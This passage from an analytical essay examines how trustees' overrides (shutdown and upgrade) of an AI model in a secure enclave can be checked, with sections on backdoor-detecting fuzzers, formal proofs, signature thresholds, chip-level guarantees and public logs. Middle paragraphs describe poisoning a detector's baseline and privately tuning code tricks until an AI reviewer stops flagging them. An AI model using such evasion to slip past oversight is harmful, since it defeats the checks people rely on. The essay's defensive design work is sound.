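The recording stage is short because the fuzzer might otherwise come across the backdoor and ROSA would record its effects as normal.

The team tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven real and ten made by researchers for testing, in runs of up to eight hours. ROSA found every backdoor at least once and succeeded in 156 of 180 runs. On average, a person had to check about seven suspicious inputs per run, spending around two minutes on each. Stringer, an older tool that looks for suspicious text in a program, found only 4 of the 17 and produced about 300 items to check per program.

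ROSA detected the backdoor whenever the fuzzer produced an input that opened it. In all 24 unsuccessful runs, the fuzzer never produced such an input. A backdoor in a Belkin router opened only for a secret web address. ROSA never found it with ordinary starting inputs, but succeeded in 7 of 10 runs after the team supplied inputs aimed at the part of the program that reads addresses.

ROSA is slow enough to be most useful for a one-off audit. A newer tool from the same researchers, Lily, examines each change to a program in ten minutes. It gives a warning only if an input makes the new version do something that is unusual for that version and that the old version did not do with the same input. Kokkonis and colleagues tested it on 13 programs, running it 20 times on each change:

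| | Individual changes | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that detected a backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Runs that raised a false alarm on safe code | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
| False alarms if Lily checked only for unusual behaviour | 14% | 20% |
| False alarms if Lily checked only for new behaviour | 10% | 58% |

Lily also identifies the lines responsible. The PHP releases differed by about 2.1 million lines on average, and Lily reduced this to 11 lines for a person to read. A reviewer can therefore dismiss false alarms quickly, which matters because backdoors are rare. If one change in 100,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 220 false alarms for every real one.

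The researchers compared Lily with an earlier machine-learning system that looks for unusual behaviour by contributors instead of examining the code. That system had caught 15 of 19 attacks, with a false-alarm rate of almost 11%. The comparison is loose because most of those attacks were kinds Lily doesn't cover. Lily's own results are also limited, because only three of its 13 backdoors came from actual attacks and the researchers had assembled the collection themselves.

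An attacker who knows about Lily could try to make it treat the backdoor's behaviour as normal. Lily's baseline for normal behaviour comes from inputs saved during earlier checks, so the attacker could first add a harmless version of the trigger and let the fuzzer save inputs that activate it. When the researchers added 100 such inputs to simulate this, Lily's detection rate fell to 54% for individual changes and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards saved inputs that make the old and new versions behave differently, restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms from 18 to 215 in 8,640 runs on safe changes.

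### Testing the trustees' code

These detection rates probably don't apply to the trustees' override. A fuzzer can discover a secret word or web address by trying inputs and watching how far each one gets, but it cannot guess a valid signature. Kokkonis and colleagues left the XZ Utils backdoor out of ROSA's tests because it opened only for someone with a particular private key. If a dishonest programmer added a secret sixth key to the trustees' code, ROSA would be unlikely to find it.

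A and B can partly solve this by compiling a test version with their own trustee keys, so that the fuzzer can sign orders. But ROSA might still miss a loosened rule, such as one that accepts three signatures from the same trustee. An upgrade signed that way takes almost the same route through the code as a proper upgrade and makes the same kinds of request to the operating system, so ROSA would find no difference when comparing the two. The disclosed override can therefore hide an unlisted path from a program as well as from a human reviewer.

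Another limitation is that Lily examines only changes, so it would not report the fault if it was already in the code when A and B began using Lily. Its developers suggest using ROSA once to check the existing code and Lily from then on.

A small program with exact rules allows a better test than either tool provides. ROSA has to infer what is normal because it must work on programs that have no written rules. Because A and B wrote down the enclave's rules, their tester can check after each input whether the enclave followed them.

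For the shutdown rule, the tester can even try every possible sequence of three signatures. Five trustees can produce 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 of them. The model should stop in the 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences signed by three different people and continue running in the other 65, where somebody has signed more than once. A computer could test all 125 in moments and would certainly expose the code that lets one trustee sign three times.

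The same method would fail against a trigger that depends on a secret number. If the code accepts one signature whenever the order also contains a certain 128-bit number, the tester would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ orders. However, a tester can look for code that no test runs. In the projects that Kokkonis and colleagues measured, the fuzzer could reach only about 32% of the changed lines on average, so a few more unreachable lines would hardly attract attention. But in a program of a few hundred lines, A and B can insist that tests run every line or that somebody explains why they don't. The attackers in the XZ Utils case disabled automatic fuzzing, perhaps because they feared that unreachable code would be noticed.

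AI models that review code can read a suspicious line without having to trigger it, so they could flag an unexplained sixth key. They are also cheap enough to run on every version. But ten runs of the same model are unlikely to be independent, and the earlier calculation shows how little ten reviewers achieve if they share a blind spot. A dishonest programmer could also test a trick on the same model in private and revise the trick until the model no longer flagged it.

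AI models write code too, which gives reviewers more to read. A and B can keep the trustees' rules short, but they have less control over the libraries and operating system in the enclave. If those grow faster than reviewers can examine them, the audit will cover a smaller share of the code each year, even if the reviewers improve.

### Proving the three-signature rule

Tests and reviews can miss flaws. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, avoids this problem for that property. For the trustees' code, a natural property to prove is that the privileged state is reachable only with three valid trustee signatures.

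To make this precise, let V(s) be the set of trustees whose valid signatures on the current order the code has received by the time it reaches state s, and let |V(s)| be the number of trustees in that set. The property is

for every reachable state s: if s is privileged, then |V(s)| ≥ 3

Because V(s) contains trustees rather than signatures, someone who signs three times counts only once.

The proof treats the program as Thomas and Francillon do, as a machine with an initial state i and a function δ that gives the next state. It has two steps:

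1. Show that the statement is true of i. This is easy, because nobody has privileged access when the program starts.
2. Show that if the statement is true of a state s, it is also true of δ(s, c) for every condition c that could arise.

Every reachable state comes from i by some number of moves, so the statement holds for all of them. The proof covers all 2¹²⁸ possible orders without testing any of them.

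Suppose the programmer uses a counter, n, and opens the privileged state when n reaches 3. To complete the proof, the programmer must also show that n always equals |V(s)|. In the faulty code, after one trustee has signed twice, n = 2 but |V(s)| = 1. A third signature from the same person makes n = 3, and the code enters the privileged state while |V(s)| is still 1. The proof fails at this step, so the programmer knows where to look. It would also fail if the code accepted a secret sixth key, because a signature with that key adds no trustee to V(s). The proof fails whether the programmer made a mistake or planted the flaw.

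The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, a small operating system kernel (the central program that controls a computer's memory and hardware). In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code, fewer than 10,000 lines, meets its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler was correct, that the hardware worked as described, and that the start-up code and the short parts written in assembly language had no mistakes. The developers later removed the compiler assumption for some processors by checking the compiled binary itself.

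A proof about the trustees' code would need similar assumptions, and several of the attacks on enclaves would break them:

| What the proof would assume | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|
| The stated property is what A and B want | It leaves out the 30 days of silence |
| The program has the right list of keys | The cloud company replaces the list with its own keys |
| The binary does what the source says | The compiler adds a sixth key |
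| Nothing else can alter the program's memory | An intruder takes over another program in the enclave |
| The hardware keeps its secrets | Someone reads a signing key from the memory bus |

A gap in the property is easy to overlook. The property above doesn't include B's silence, so code that let three trustees upgrade the model on any day would still satisfy it. A and B would need a separate property for upgrades that includes the 30 days, and its proof would have to assume that the clock is right. Reviewers are therefore still necessary, but they can concentrate on the few lines that state the property. A hospital administrator could read those lines too and might well notice that the 30 days are missing.

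The proof also has to cover every way to reach the privileged state. If another program in the enclave can read the key to the weights, an attacker can bypass the routine that counts signatures. This is another reason to put the key and the approval rules in a small fixed program. A verified kernel such as seL4 could keep the rest of the software out of that program's memory, so A and B would not have to prove anything about the millions of lines that run the model.

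Upgrading the small program itself is harder, because a proof about today's code doesn't apply to its replacement. One solution is for the trustees to submit each new version with a proof that it still obeys the approval rules. The old program would check the proof before handing over the key. A computer can check a proof much more easily than a person can write one. The trustees could then repair the small program but could not use a repair to remove the approval rules.

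Such a proof would finally justify the claim that there is no unlisted way around the three-signature rule. But it would cover only signatures, so it would still hold if one person had all five trustees' keys.

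## Who may use the override, and who can check them

A proof can establish that the enclave never acts on fewer than three trustees' signatures, but neither the proof nor the code can show who holds the keys or whether three of the trustees have the same employer. The code can measure 30 days of silence, but it can't check whether the model has a dangerous fault that would justify a shutdown, so it has to accept three trustees' claim that there is one.

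A and B can therefore fix the number of signatures in the code, but they need other evidence about the people who sign.

### How many signatures to require

Requiring more signatures makes wrongful use harder, but it also makes it more likely that too few trustees are available in an emergency. Suppose that in a given year each of the five trustees has a 5% chance of misusing their key or losing it to a thief. Suppose too that each has a 10% chance of being out of reach when an emergency comes, and that all these events are independent. With a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that enough keys are in the wrong hands is

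10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The trustees fail to act if at most two of them are available, which has a chance of

10(0.9)²(0.1)³ + 5(0.9)(0.1)⁴ + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

| Signatures required | Wrongful use | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |

The best threshold depends on how bad wrongful use would be compared with failing to act. Assume that one emergency occurs during the year. Going from three signatures to four lowers the chance of wrongful use by about 0.11 percentage points and raises the chance of failing to act by about 7.3 points, so it makes sense only if wrongful use is at least 65 times as bad as failing to act. If emergencies come once in ten years, that ratio falls to about 6.5. Going from two signatures to three makes sense if wrongful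 use is at least 0.4 times as bad as failing to act.

A and B require the same number of trustees to sign a shutdown as an upgrade, which is hard to justify on these figures. A wrongful shutdown interrupts a service, while a missed one could leave a dangerous model running, so two signatures might be enough. A wrongful upgrade could give away the weights, which is a good argument for requiring four. The trustees also have a month of silence in which to find a missing colleague, so 10% is probably too high for upgrades.

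The calculation depends heavily on the trustees being independent. Suppose that three of them work for the same company and sign whatever it tells them to. Their keys then behave like one, with a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands together and a 10% chance of being unavailable together:

| Signatures required | Wrongful use | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 5% | 10% |
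| 4 of 5 | 0.5% | 10.9% |

With a 3-of-5 rule, wrongful use is more than 40 times as likely as before, because the company can act alone and nobody can act without it. The source code, the measurement and the proof are the same in both tables.

A court has less control than an employer because it gets involved only occasionally. If there is a 1% chance that a court will order three trustees to sign an upgrade that A and B never wanted, the total chance of such an upgrade rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring a fourth signature, from someone outside the court's reach, brings it back to about 0.1%. A and B should therefore make sure that no single country or employer has enough trustees to meet the threshold. They should also check who could block an action by refusing to sign. Under a k-of-n rule, that takes n − k + 1 people, which is three for 3-of-5 but only two for 4-of-5.

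More trustees can reduce both risks. With the original probabilities, a 9-of-12 rule fails to act 2.6% of the time, and the chance of wrongful use is less than one in a billion. The second figure is not believable as the total risk, because it covers only separate thefts. Those are no longer the main danger, and A and B should worry about whatever all twelve trustees share, such as a brand of signing device or a source of false information.

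### States as trustees for AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting similar powers into AI chips. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that reads the data going in and out. This processor could certify claims about how the owner has used the chip, such as how much computing went into training a model, and enforce rules by blocking the chip. The design would be open source so that rival states could audit it. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states".

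Who sets the rules matters more than anything an auditor could find in the code. The guarantee processor lets the owner make believable promises if the owner sets the rules, but if foreign governments set them, it lets those governments control the chip remotely. The hardware could be identical in both cases, with only the list of authorised keys changed.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists among its design goals that authorised parties can update the guarantees and that the system has no "surveillance/control backdoors". It also wants the system to control the use of the chip. These goals are compatible because, as the paper explains, the backdoors it rules out are for *secret* surveillance or control. This is close to NIST's definition, and it would allow an openly listed group to have the power to change the rules. That arrangement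 would not satisfy Nvidia, which wants the user to be in control.

Petrie and Aarne also give sample code for a k-of-n approval. The code computes a hash of the new firmware, then goes through the signatures, skipping any signer who is not on the authorised list or has already been counted. It checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key and accepts the update once it has counted k signers. One trustee therefore can't be counted three times by signing three times. But the code counts each listed signer separately, so a government that got two of its agencies onto the list would have two votes, and a code review would not reveal this.

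They suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing a number within a fixed range might need a smaller one. A and B could likewise require fewer signatures for a bounded override than for an upgrade.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) has the most detailed discussion of who should sign. In its basic design, a few major states or groups of states are the approvers, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months, and a chip without a valid version locks itself. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the old one.

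If there are five approvers and each has a 10% chance of being unavailable, they will fail to reach the unanimity needed to change the rules at least 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of the time, even if they never disagree. Extending the existing rules takes only three of the five, and at least three will be available more than 99% of the time. So it is hard to change the rules but easy to keep the chips running. Without the extension, a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign anything.

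The extension allows another kind of cheating, though. Suppose that all the approvers sign stricter rules, but a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old ones and use it in some of their data centres. If those few are enough for an extension, their chips will accept it and have no way to detect that stricter rules exist. Chips could report which version they are running, but a government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs, and leave the details to further research. A signature is enough to prove that an approver signed something, but Aarne and Petrie say that proving an approver did not sign would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

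Aarne and Petrie also consider letting k of n states change the rules. The danger is that a majority could slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. They say a state would need n − k votes to protect itself, but it would need n − k + 1. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two refusals still leave three states that can sign.

A baseline ruleset could still give some protection to a state without a veto, because it always allows small-scale computing whatever the approvers decide. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline would be difficult to build into early versions, and if someone found a security flaw in it, the approvers could not fix the flaw without the users' cooperation. Another option is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter. Owners would have no reason to fear future versions, but the approvers could not respond to a newly discovered danger.

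### Votes and recovery shares

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, software for jointly governed services, separates the right to approve an action from possession of the secret needed to carry it out. Members vote on proposals under a "constitution", a short program that defines what counts as approval, and the service records proposals and votes in its ledger. The recovery procedure requires both a vote and members' shares of the recovery secret, which are needed to decrypt the old ledger.

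Secret sharing works as follows when three of five members must cooperate. If s is the secret, the program picks two random numbers, a and b, and defines

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

using arithmetic modulo a large prime number. The first member gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5). Any three of these points determine the whole curve, and therefore f(0) = s. Two points reveal nothing, because for every possible value of s there is a curve that passes through both.

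Requiring three shares to recover a secret has an advantage over having the enclave count three signatures. A bug in the counting code can make the enclave accept two signatures, but it can't let two members recover the secret.

With secret sharing, three members who still have their shares could also meet privately, combine them on a laptop and recover the secret without a vote or any record. Signatures can't be misused this way because they have no effect until the enclave accepts them. A and B should therefore give the trustees signing keys and keep the key to the weights inside the enclave.

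### Councils that can rewrite a blockchain

Some of the most powerful overrides belong to the security councils of rollups, which are networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and record the results there. A council can replace a rollup's main contracts in an emergency. For a rollup to get the middle grade from L2BEAT, a website that rates rollups, its council must have at least eight publicly named members, and at least 75% of them must sign any decision. The council must also include enough people from outside the organisation that runs the rollup that they could block a decision together. In a council of eight, six must sign, so at least three must be outsiders.

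These criteria cover facts about the members that the code can't show, so somebody has to find out who they are and whom they work for. A published name is easier to investigate than a public key, but an outsider may still have a financial interest in the rollup.

For its highest grade, L2BEAT also tries to guard against false emergencies. The council may act immediately only on faults that the contracts can detect themselves, such as the system accepting proofs of two contradictory results. For other upgrades, users must have at least 30 days to leave. A and B could copy this for technical failures, but no program can reliably detect that a model has become dangerous, so the shutdown will still depend on somebody's judgement.

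In April 2026, the council of Arbitrum, a large rollup, showed how much such a power can do. Thieves had taken $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project, and about $71.1 million of it was at an Arbitrum address, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council froze it:

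1. The council replaced a contract on Ethereum with a version that could send a transaction as if it came from somebody else.
2. It used this to send the money from the thief's address to one that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock.
3. It put the original contract back.

The steps ran as a single action, so nobody else could use the new function between them. Arbitrum dates the freeze to 11:26pm on 21 April, New York time, but The Block had reported it by 12:26am that day, so it almost certainly happened on 20 April. Mistakes like this are a good reason to have the system itself record when people use an override.

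Most of the replies to Arbitrum's announcement supported the freeze, but several people asked for rules about when the council may act. The council used its power narrowly, but the power itself is very broad. Nine of its twelve members can replace the contracts, and Robby Greenfield pointed out in one reply that the same method could impersonate any address. Another reply praised the council for having authority only "within a narrow scope". According to NewsBTC, Arbitrum said the council had acted with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity. The code could not have checked that information or required the council to have any.

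### When a court wants the override

In February 2023, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis, which ran a website for managing cryptocurrency loans, to help recover assets from a theft a year earlier. The thief had deposited some of the proceeds through Oasis. Administrators could change the contracts involved through an account that needed four of twelve signatures, and Oasis used this account to move assets worth about $225 million to a third party that the court had authorised. Oasis said that this access existed only to protect users' assets from attack.

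The signers used the power to recover money from a thief, a purpose that, by Oasis's own account, it was not designed for. A higher threshold might not have prevented this, because it does not stop signers who all agree to obey the same court. A and B could choose trustees in several countries, but a court might still order A or B to instruct them. The trustees' contracts should therefore say whose instructions they may follow.

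The Arbitrum freeze shows that an override can also attract new claims. By early May, a court order prohibited anyone from transferring the frozen money, according to a post quoted by ForkLog. Lawyers for people with a 2015 judgment against North Korea wanted to collect the money, on the theory that the thieves were North Korean. Before the freeze, only the thieves could have handed it over, and a court order was unlikely to make them do so. Once the council had moved the money, a court could restrain identifiable people. The same could happen to the weights if one of A's creditors learned that three trustees could release them.

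### Orders that nobody may mention

The orders in the Oasis and Arbitrum cases became public, but a government may also order someone to use an override and forbid them to mention it. *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, a part of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, sets out a similar power in British law. The Secretary of State may give a company a technical capability notice, which can require it to change its service to give the authorities access to data. The company must comply, and it may not reveal that the notice exists without the Secretary of State's permission.

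An independent senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, checks these notices. A commissioner who refuses to approve one must give written reasons, according to the 2016 text in a database run by GUARDINT, a research project on the oversight of intelligence agencies. The Secretary of State may then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide instead. The public normally learns nothing about any of this.

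Apple's dispute with the Home Office shows how hard it is to find out about the use of such a power. Apple brought a claim in early 2025. As the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) recounts, the Home Office wanted to keep even the claim's existence secret, but the tribunal made the parties and the subject public that April. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Apple's encrypted data. By October, the Financial Times had reported that Britain issued a new order in September.

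The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. According to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026), the newer notice reportedly applies only to British users, while the earlier one also covered Americans. The government let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General, but two members of Congress complained to the tribunal that Apple could not discuss the details with Congress.

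On 19 November 2026, the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer keep secret that it had served a notice on Apple. The judges wrote that anyone "with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" this (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers while the Home Office refused to confirm anything in public. The contents of the notice remain secret for now. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. One is whether the power covers interception outside the UK, and the other is whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

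The law had been public for years, but people learned about its use on Apple mainly from leaks and from an American official's social media post. Similarly, a hospital might know every detail of the 30-day upgrade rule and still not know whether anyone had used it.

The measurement might not reveal a secret upgrade. The old code gives the key to a new enclave, but the published rules don't require the old enclave to stop running. It could keep serving A and the hospital, with its measurement unchanged, while a second enclave running different software used the same weights elsewhere.

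### No use without a public record

A and B can prevent this by making publication a condition of the upgrade:

1. Three trustees sign an order that contains the new measurement and their reason for the upgrade.
2. They submit the order to a transparency log, which returns a signed receipt.
3. The enclave checks the signatures and the receipt, and gives up the key only if they are valid.

The trustees then can't carry out an upgrade and forget to report it. They also can't obey an order to upgrade secretly, unless somebody breaks the hardware or corrupts the log. Independent witnesses should also sign the receipt, in case the log's operator is dishonest. A government could still forbid A and B to use a system that publishes such orders, but it would have to do so before it needed the trustees' help.

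The override can also fail because the log is unavailable. If the log is down 1% of the time, the chance that a 3-of-5 upgrade fails when needed rises from about 0.9% to 1.8%. This is probably acceptable for an upgrade that already takes a month, but less so for a shutdown, since the cloud company could keep a dangerous model running by blocking access to the log. The enclave should therefore shut down immediately when ordered, then refuse to restart until the order is in the log.

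Receipts would also help with the secret extensions that Aarne and Petrie worry about. If a chip accepted an extension only with a receipt, the other approvers could see the extension in the log. The chip would not need an internet connection, because its owner could deliver the receipt with the extension.

Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer applied a similar idea to police access to encrypted messages in a 2021 paper, *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*. In one design, the police can read only messages encrypted after a warrant becomes active. The other design also covers older messages. It uses witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone with the solution to a particular problem can open it. Here, the solution is a proof that the warrant appears in a public ledger, so nobody has to keep a master key that a thief could steal or an official could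 use secretly.

Green and his co-authors argue that access to old messages needs something about as powerful as witness encryption, which nobody has made efficient enough for everyday use. An enclave can enforce the same condition with a few lines of ordinary code. But its protection depends on the hardware, so someone who extracts the key from the chip can ignore the log.

A public record can omit or delay some details. Green and his co-authors let the designers decide what each warrant makes public, such as statistics instead of a suspect's name. If announcing their reason early would help an attacker, the trustees could publish a hash of it immediately and the full text after 90 days. They should always publish the new measurement at once, because the hospital needs it to decide whether to leave.

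### Emergencies that become routine

Hospitals have long used overrides that leave a record. Many patient record systems have a "break-glass" function, named after the glass over a fire alarm. A doctor who normally has no access to a patient's record can open it by giving a reason, and the system logs the event for later review. Reviewing the access afterwards makes sense in a hospital because a doctor may need an unconscious patient's record within seconds, and the patient could die while the doctor waits for two colleagues to approve.

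Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of such a system in Norway in 2006. In one month, staff used the exception for roughly half of the patients whose records they opened. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was too common to count as exceptional, and that the logs were too large to check for misuse. Most of these staff probably had good reasons, since the ordinary rules often left out people who needed a record. But a curious employee who looked up a neighbour could have given the same reason as everyone else.

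If a hospital logs 100,000 exceptional accesses a month and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 8,300 hours, or the full-time work of some 52 people. The hospital could check a random sample instead, but a 1% sample would probably miss someone who looked up a single neighbour.

A and B should have far fewer entries to check, though even powerful overrides can be used regularly. About five weeks after the freeze, Arbitrum's council acted again, this time to repair a flaw in one of its governance contracts. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of 24 May says that no funds were at risk and that the repair took less than three days from the first warning. The repair may have been sensible, but it suggests that an emergency power can become the convenient way to do maintenance.

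To discourage this, A and B could require someone other than the trustees to review each use within 30 days and publish the result. The reviewer would need access to the evidence behind the order, since the log contains only what the trustees chose to write. If the reviewer found that three trustees had declared an emergency without good reason, A and B could jointly replace them. Before signing a contract, the hospital could also ask how often the trustees had used each power.
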